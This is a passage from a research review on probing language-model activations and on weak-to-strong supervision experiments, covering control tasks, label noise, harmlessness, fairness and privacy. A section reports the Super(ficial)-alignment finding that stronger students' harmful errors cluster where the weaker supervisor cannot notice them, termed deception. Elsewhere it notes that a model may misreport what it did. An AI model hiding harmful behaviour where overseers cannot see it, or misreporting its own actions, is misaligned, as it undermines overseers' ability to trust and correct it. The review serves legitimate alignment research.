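| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These accuracies come from sentences that the probes had not seen, but the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right. Testing on new sentences doesn't prevent memorisation if the words also appeared in training. Reducing the gap between training and test accuracy wasn't enough to prevent it either. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input during training, made some of the larger probes less selective.

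Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make words easier to recognise. A comparison of two model sizes could go wrong in the same way if words were easier to recognise from the larger model's activations.

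Memorised words are much less useful in Wu and Wei's truth test, which uses held-out relations, than in their general harm test. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, but their minimal pairs limit how much any one word can reveal.

A control that shuffles labels can also keep part of the data's structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will lead to a successful answer. Copying works more often from earlier positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5-7B. A truth study could similarly shuffle labels within each relation and repeat the control at every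 model size.

### Problems with random-label controls

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task do not resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but here it always has the same tag. A probe does best by simply memorising each word's tag, so the task may be too easy to be a fair comparison.

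*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. On a control task with random tags, it reached 74.5% accuracy, 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although an earlier test had shown the opposite. The control assumes that any success on random labels comes from the probe, but activations also identify words, which can help with those labels. A larger model might do better on the control task for this reason, so subtracting the control score could hide a real improvement with size.

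*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids this subtraction by measuring how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, a probe trains on a growing share of the data and predicts the next block each time, and its total prediction loss gives the code length. The code is short when the labels follow a regular pattern that the probe learns early, and long when the probe has to memorise them. Wu and Wei did not calculate code lengths, but their learning curves contain similar information.

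### Giving every model the same number of dimensions

The most direct way to control for vector length is to reduce every model's activations to the same number of dimensions before fitting the probes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) recommends using fewer features, partly because a probe that can fit random labels gives meaningless measurements. With 64 dimensions, the chance that a probe can separate 4,000 randomly labeled examples is negligible for models of every size.

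Probes can work well with few dimensions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* keeps the 16 directions along which activations vary most, and changing this number to anything from 4 to 64 moved the best accuracy by at most five percentage points. Researchers also have to choose how to equalise models of different sizes. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) keeps enough directions to explain 95% of the variation, which leaves between 97 and 184 depending on the model and the data split, so a larger model could still end up with more dimensions.

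Keeping only the directions of greatest variation can also discard the concept. In the toy example at the start, the number that separated true from false barely varied, so reducing the data to one dimension this way would have removed it. Truth is more salient in some models than in others, so a size trend that appeared only after such a reduction might reflect salience rather than separability. A fixed random projection, chosen without regard to variation, would be a useful second check.

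Wu and Wei replaced the linear probe with two linear maps that pass through 4, 16 or 64 dimensions, and the results stayed within two seed errors of the ordinary probe in 201 of 210 cases. This shows that the change in probe design makes little difference, but it doesn't test the effect of vector length. An ordinary linear probe already reduces the whole activation vector to a single score. The two maps together compute the same kind of weighted sum, and training can still choose the weights from the full vector.

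Marks and Tegmark's two-dimensional projections come closer to a proper control because they are computed without the labels. The number comparisons line up only at 70B, and this cannot be because longer vectors make the labels easier to fit. Teo and colleagues' plots of emotion have the same advantage, but the models they compare come from different families.

| Study | Controls relevant to vector length | Where they apply |
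|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Projection to two dimensions without labels | LLaMA-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B |
| Bao and colleagues | Random weights | Llama-3.1-8B, one layer and one topic |
| Teo and colleagues | Projection to two dimensions without labels; held-out emotions | Models from several families |
| Wu and Wei | Held-out relations for truth; label counts; checkpoints at a fixed size | Up to seven sizes per family; checkpoints for OLMo-3 at 7B and 32B |

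None of these studies fitted probes to random-weight models at several sizes or reduced the activations of all models to a common dimension before measuring probe error. Both tests would be straightforward on the seven Qwen2.5 models, where Wu and Wei have already measured the trend to be explained.

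## Training experiments with weak labels

Better separation would help developers most if it made flawed labels good enough to train on. Wu and Wei found that probes on larger models need fewer labels, but nearly all of their truth labels were correct. Human supervisors make systematic mistakes, which a model can learn along with the concept.

### Truth against the supervisor's mistakes

A simple example shows when this happens. Suppose a rater labels a chatbot's answers as correct or incorrect. Let t be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and let s be +1 for an answer that sounds confident and −1 for one that sounds hesitant. Half of the answers are correct, half sound confident, and the two properties are independent. The rater checks a random 80% of the answers and labels them by t, but labels the other 20% by s. Since s matches t for half of that 20%, the labels are 90%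 accurate.

The language model in training represents each answer by two numbers, (t, a·s), where a is the strength of the confidence feature relative to truth. The answers labelled correct have an average activation of (0.8, 0.2a), and those labelled incorrect average (−0.8, −0.2a). A difference-in-means probe therefore points along (0.8, 0.2a) and gives each answer the score

0.8t + 0.2a²s.

The strength a appears squared because it affects both the probe's direction and the answer's own activation. Where t and s agree, the score agrees with both. Where they disagree, the larger term wins, which is truth if a is below 2 and confidence if a is above 2:

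| a | Score of a confident but incorrect answer | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | 100% |
| 1.9 | −0.08 | 100% |
| 2.1 | +0.08 | 50% |
| 3 | +1.00 | 50% |

When a is below 2, the probe corrects every mistake the rater made. When a is above 2, it classifies answers only by how confident they sound and is much less accurate than the labels it was trained on. In general, if the rater checks a share r of the answers, the threshold is √(r/(1 − r)), which is 3 for a rater who checks 90% and about 1.2 for one who checks 60%.

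A probe trained on correct labels would be perfect at every value of a. A study of linear separability would therefore report the same result for models with a = 1 and a = 3, even though the rater's labels work perfectly on one and fail on the other.

Random errors are far less harmful, because they shorten the probe's vector without changing its direction. In a limited sample, the labels still correlate somewhat with s by chance, and a strong confidence feature magnifies the effect. At a = 3, with 10% of the labels wrong at random, about 500 labels keep this effect small enough for the probe to favor truth over confidence in roughly 95% of samples. Adding more labels solves this problem but does not help with systematic errors.

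Logistic regression without a weight penalty also follows truth at any a, because it can offset a strong feature with a small weight. Its direction depends on the labels for answers where t and s disagree, and 80% of those labels follow t. A strong weight penalty removes this protection and turns the solution into the difference-in-means direction. Very short training has a similar effect, since the first step of gradient descent from zero weights goes in that direction. The protection also depends on the rater skipping answers at random. If another feature marked the unchecked answers, a flexible enough model could learn to use s on only those answers and reproduce every label.

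*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a richer version of this problem. In its example, models must tell cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A weak model learns from correct labels, then labels new pictures to train a stronger one. If exceptions to the usual background are equally common in both sets of pictures, the strong model always outperforms the weak one once it has enough weak labels. If the rates differ, it can fail to do so even with unlimited weak labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. But the theory defines the stronger model as the one that separates animal from background more cleanly, so it assumes the benefit of strength rather than deriving it.

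The effect of model size on weak supervision thus depends on how salient the supervisor's mistakes are relative to truth, which a² measures in the worked model. If a larger model represents both twice as strongly, a and the probe stay the same. As models grow, truth does seem to become more salient relative to some other features, such as word association in negated statements, but those features are not a supervisor's mistakes. A larger model should also be better at predicting what people get wrong, so a could rise with size. The probing studies above did not compare the salience of truth with that of a supervisor's mistakes, and the closest evidence comes from training experiments.

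### How much students recovered in 2023

Burns and colleagues tested students from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining computation spanned seven orders of magnitude. Smaller models in the family, finetuned on correct labels, acted as supervisors. For each pair, Burns and colleagues measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student trained on weak labels − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor).

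If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% with weak labels and 90% with correct ones, the recovered share is 50%. The effect of student size depended on the task:

| Task | Recovered share | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, including ethics, common sense and sentiment | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for small gaps | Falls |
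| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

The preference task is the closest of these to the way developers train assistants, and it went worst.

A stronger student can be more accurate while recovering a smaller share of the gap. In an image experiment, Burns and colleagues used an old network, AlexNet, to label pictures for training linear probes on two stronger networks. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The probe on the weaker of the two networks reached 60.7%, against 63.7% with correct labels, so it recovered 58% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy with correct labels. The probe on the stronger network reached 64.2%, against 74.9% with correct labels, so it recovered 42% of a wider gap. The recovered share measures how much of a model's ability the labels elicit, so a far more capable model could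 be more accurate while more of its ability went unused.

### Which mistakes students copy

Larger students agreed less often with their supervisors, and agreement fell most steeply on the examples the supervisor got wrong. One would expect this if truth became more salient relative to the supervisor's mistakes as models grew. Burns and colleagues found the drop surprising, because larger students have more capacity to fit mistakes and the training rewarded them for doing so.

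However, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy measured against correct labels often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task. This can't be done in practice, because finding the peak requires correct labels.

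Burns and colleagues also varied how easily a student could copy its supervisor's mistakes. They took activations for science questions from a mid-sized model and fitted supervisor probes that used only the first k numbers of each activation vector. The student probe used all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was far more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the worked model predicts.

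Another experiment added a sentence to every prompt stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The average recovered share fell from about 20% to 0.2%, which corresponds to a very large value of a in the worked model.

The favourable trend with size may therefore depend on the supervisor. The students had been trained on a great deal of human writing but not to predict small language models, whose mistakes they may have represented only faintly. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human judgements saliently, including wrong ones, so a student that ignores GPT-2's mistakes might still copy a person's.

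### Probes and salience in the same experiments

Burns and colleagues found that linear probes fitted on weak labels gave trends similar to finetuning, though with lower accuracy. Finetuning on weak labels also made the correct answer more linearly separable in the model's activations. A probe fitted with correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on the model finetuned on weak labels. This increase closed 60% of the gap between the probe on the original model and finetuning with correct labels.

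Separability is thus partly a result of training, and measuring it on a base model can understate what a probe would find after finetuning. But the last step used correct labels, so the finetuned model could have a clear truth direction while its own answers followed the weak labels.

Prompting results also suggest that knowledge is easier to elicit from larger models. Prompting with five correctly labeled examples worked poorly at most model sizes, but for the largest models it rivalled finetuning on many tasks. When the prompt contained weak labels, the largest students again performed nearly as well as finetuned ones, or better. Many of these tasks resemble text in pretraining data, so the result may not extend to abilities that no person has written about.

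In later work, larger students also recovered a larger share on some tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used GPT-2 as the supervisor in experiments where the kind of data shifts. With ordinary finetuning, Qwen2.5 recovered 11% at 0.5B and 30% at 7B, while Llama recovered 3% at 1B and 17% at 8B. The Llama models come from different releases, and two sizes per family are too few to show the shape of the trend. With the paper's own training method, which combines three supervisors, Llama recovered 16% at 1B and 21% at 8B, so better use of the labels removed most of the difference between the sizes.

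### Harmlessness at several student sizes

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models to recognise unsafe prompts. The supervisor scored 0.725, a student trained on its labels 0.750 and a student trained on correct labels 0.863, so the weak labels recovered 18% of the gap between the supervisor and the student with correct labels. For the toxicity of generated text, they report that 37% of the gap was recovered, but their own formula gives 63% from their scores (0.259, 0.222 and 0.200 in the same order, where lower is better), and 37% is the share that remained. They used one student size for the safety task, so these results show that weak labels can help with harm, but not how the effect changes with model size.

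Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied student size in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained models on CAI-Harmless, which pairs a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt, to score the preferred response higher. The students ranged from 160M to 1B parameters in the Pythia family and from GPT-2-Medium to GPT-2-XL. This test leaves little room for improvement, because the smallest Pythia model, with 70M parameters, already reaches 92.45% with correct labels.

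Longer training made the students' accuracy fall towards that of their supervisors. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ended with lower accuracy than its supervisor, GPT-2-Base, which scored 90.95%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2-XL's greater capacity to fit the weak labels. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copy fewer mistakes, but they trained for only a short time. A larger model may be slower to learn the mistakes but better able to fit them if training continues.

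Yao and colleagues also proved a limit on the student's gain:

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C √(disagreement between student and supervisor),

where C is a constant and both error and disagreement are differences between probability distributions. A student can do much better than its supervisor only if the two disagree substantially. Ordinary training on weak labels reduces exactly this disagreement, so the procedure works against its own purpose if it runs for too long.

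In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined where harmlessness fails when a student has a second goal. They used the same dataset, with supervisors and students ranging from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B, and added Llama models up to 70B in further tests. In one setup, they rewarded students for harmful predictions during training. In another, they trained students to be helpful as well as harmless, and helpfulness can conflict with refusing harmful requests. Students trained only for harmlessness were more harmless than their supervisors in most pairings, and in some pairings this held even with a second goal.

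Yang and colleagues then looked at the examples that a student got right when trained for harmlessness alone but wrong when it also had the second goal. They call such an error deception if the student knew the example and the supervisor did not. A model counted as knowing an example if its confidence was at least 0.75 after training on correct labels. Deception made up about 20% or more of these errors in nearly every pairing and sometimes above 50%. The share rose with the student's capability and fell with the supervisor's.

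The term suggests an intention that the evidence does not establish. In the setup with rewards for harmful predictions, the training objective alone produces part of the pattern. Let p be the supervisor's confidence in the harmless response. Once the student's confidence in that response drops below 0.5, the reward for harm applies at half the weight of the weak label, and the combined loss is lowest when the student's confidence is p/1.5. That value is below 0.5 only if p is below 0.75, so training corrects a harmful prediction when p is above 0.75 and preserves it when p is below. The same cut-off defines what the supervisor knows, so mistakes would be concentrated in the cases it does not know even if the student could not detect them.

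This argument does not cover the setup with helpfulness training, where the pattern also appeared. Yang and colleagues considered whether the pattern arises only because stronger students know more things that their supervisors do not. That is not the whole explanation, because with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor, the share of mistakes in this area of knowledge grew faster than the area itself. Whatever the mechanism, as the gap between student and supervisor widens, more of the lost harmlessness falls where the supervisor cannot notice it, and an average accuracy would not show this.

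None of these experiments trains a model to be honest. The closest task is judging whether a given answer is correct, as in the science questions Burns and colleagues used. A model can learn to judge other people's answers accurately and still misreport what it did itself.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, asked whether a student can pick up properties other than accuracy from a weaker supervisor. Their main supervisor was a Pythia model with 14M parameters and their main student had 410M. They compared three training strategies: ordinary finetuning of both models, extra training for the property in the supervisor only, and extra training in both. They counted a property as transferring if the student did better than the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels did better still:

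| Property | Test | Ordinary training | Extra training for the supervisor | Extra training for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Equal rates of "high income" predictions for men and women in census data | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to changes in style | Judging the sentiment of reworded sentences, some in Shakespearean English | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness to attack | Six language tasks with inputs altered to cause mistakes | Yes | No | Yes |
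| Privacy | Extracting private details from a model trained on company emails | No | No | No |

The clearest success is in robustness to changes in style. When only the supervisor received extra training, it got 72% of the reworded sentences right and the student got 75%. For robustness to attack, the same strategy raised the supervisor's score from 71% to 78%, but the student did not surpass the supervisor.

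Fairness transferred only when the student also received extra training, which used the sex of each person in the data, information the weak labels do not contain. The extra training for robustness to attack likewise went beyond the labels by using altered inputs. The results in the last column are therefore weak evidence that a supervisor's labels are enough, because the student learned the property partly from the extra training.

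Privacy, by contrast, was worse in the student than in the supervisor. With extra training for the supervisor only, attackers could recover 14% of the targeted text from the supervisor and 44% from the student. Extra training for the student reduced its rate to 26%, still well above the supervisor's. A larger model memorises more of its training data, and cautious labels do not prevent this. Even the student trained on correct labels was no more private than the supervisor. Some safety properties therefore do not depend on a concept that labels could bring out, and they can get worse as models grow.

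Pawelczyk and colleagues repeated the tests with a 70M supervisor and a 1B student, for four pairings in total. The fairness and style results held in all four. Robustness to attack no longer transferred with the 70M supervisor at either student size, even with extra training for both models. Two student sizes and yes-or-no outcomes cannot show a trend with scale, but the robustness result did depend on the supervisor's size.

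### Choosing which labels to use

Discarding doubtful labels might work better than waiting for models in which truth is more salient. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct and stopped helping at 70% to 80%. Yang and colleagues kept only labels that were both confident and correct, and the harmful mistakes still clustered in areas the supervisor did not know.

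In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small neural network to predict whether the supervisor's answer is correct, using the supervisor's last-layer activation at the final token instead of its stated confidence. The method is a non-linear version of the correctness probes described earlier, applied to the weak model instead of the strong one. They trained the network on a large exam benchmark with known answers, applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets and trained students on the labels it rated most likely to be correct.

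They measure recovery from the untrained student, not from the supervisor:

(student trained on weak labels − untrained student) / (student trained on correct labels − untrained student).

Their percentages are therefore not comparable with those of Burns and colleagues. In each family, the smallest model was the supervisor:

| Student | Recovered with randomly chosen weak labels | Recovered with selected weak labels |
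|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 90.8% | 113.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 48.3% | 98.9% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.0% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.0% | 103.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 101.3% |

When weak labels were chosen at random, recovery fell steeply with size in OLMo-2 and showed no clear trend in Qwen3. The 13B OLMo-2 model scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% after training on correct labels. Its supervisor scored 43.1%. Larger students did not reliably make up for poor labels. But students of every size did about as well with selected weak labels as with correct labels.

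Selection worked by making the labels much more accurate. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, about 98% of the selected labels were correct. In the worked model, labels that accurate raise the critical value of a from 2 to 4.9, so training favors truth even over a much more salient rival. The results therefore support training on a small set of nearly clean labels more than they support training on flawed ones.

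The method also needs correct answers from a related dataset and access to the supervisor's activations, which a human supervisor does not have. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the network transferred well between datasets with the same format but poorly to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. The probes discussed earlier had the same weakness.

The student's own knowledge can also help to correct the labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%, and examines how much the two models' knowledge complements each other's. Burns and colleagues had already used this idea in a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised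 the median recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, go further and use the supervisor only when the student needs it. They train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. Above 0.8, it learns from its own answer. Below that, it learns from the weak label, which they adjust towards the labels of similar questions. Their student was Qwen-14B, and the table gives the share of the gap from the supervisor's score that it recovered:

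| Supervisor | Questions | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Science | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | Yes or no, from a passage | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | Common sense | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Science | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Yes or no, from a passage | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Common sense | 21% | 21% | 45% |

Selective training gave the best result in all six rows, but the student still recovered at most half of the gap in four of them. The experiments used only one student size, so they cannot show whether the method improves with scale.

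Trusting the student's own answers also has a risk that these tests do not cover. In the worked model with a = 3, the probe confidently approves incorrect answers that sound confident, so training on its own predictions would reinforce the mistake. Liu, Dong and Lei retrained image models on the examples the models were most confident about after weak supervision, which improved results across ten pairs of models. This kind of retraining can work only if the student's confident predictions already mostly follow the intended feature.

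The student also needs some questions with correct answers to learn to estimate what it knows, though these can come from another task. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, ordinary training reached 88.1% on the science questions. Selective training reached between 89.8% and 90.7%, depending on which of three other datasets Lang and colleagues used to teach the student to make these estimates. People could supply correct answers for such a dataset today. With a far more capable student, they could do so only for questions that people can answer, and the student's estimates would also have to be accurate on questions that people can't.
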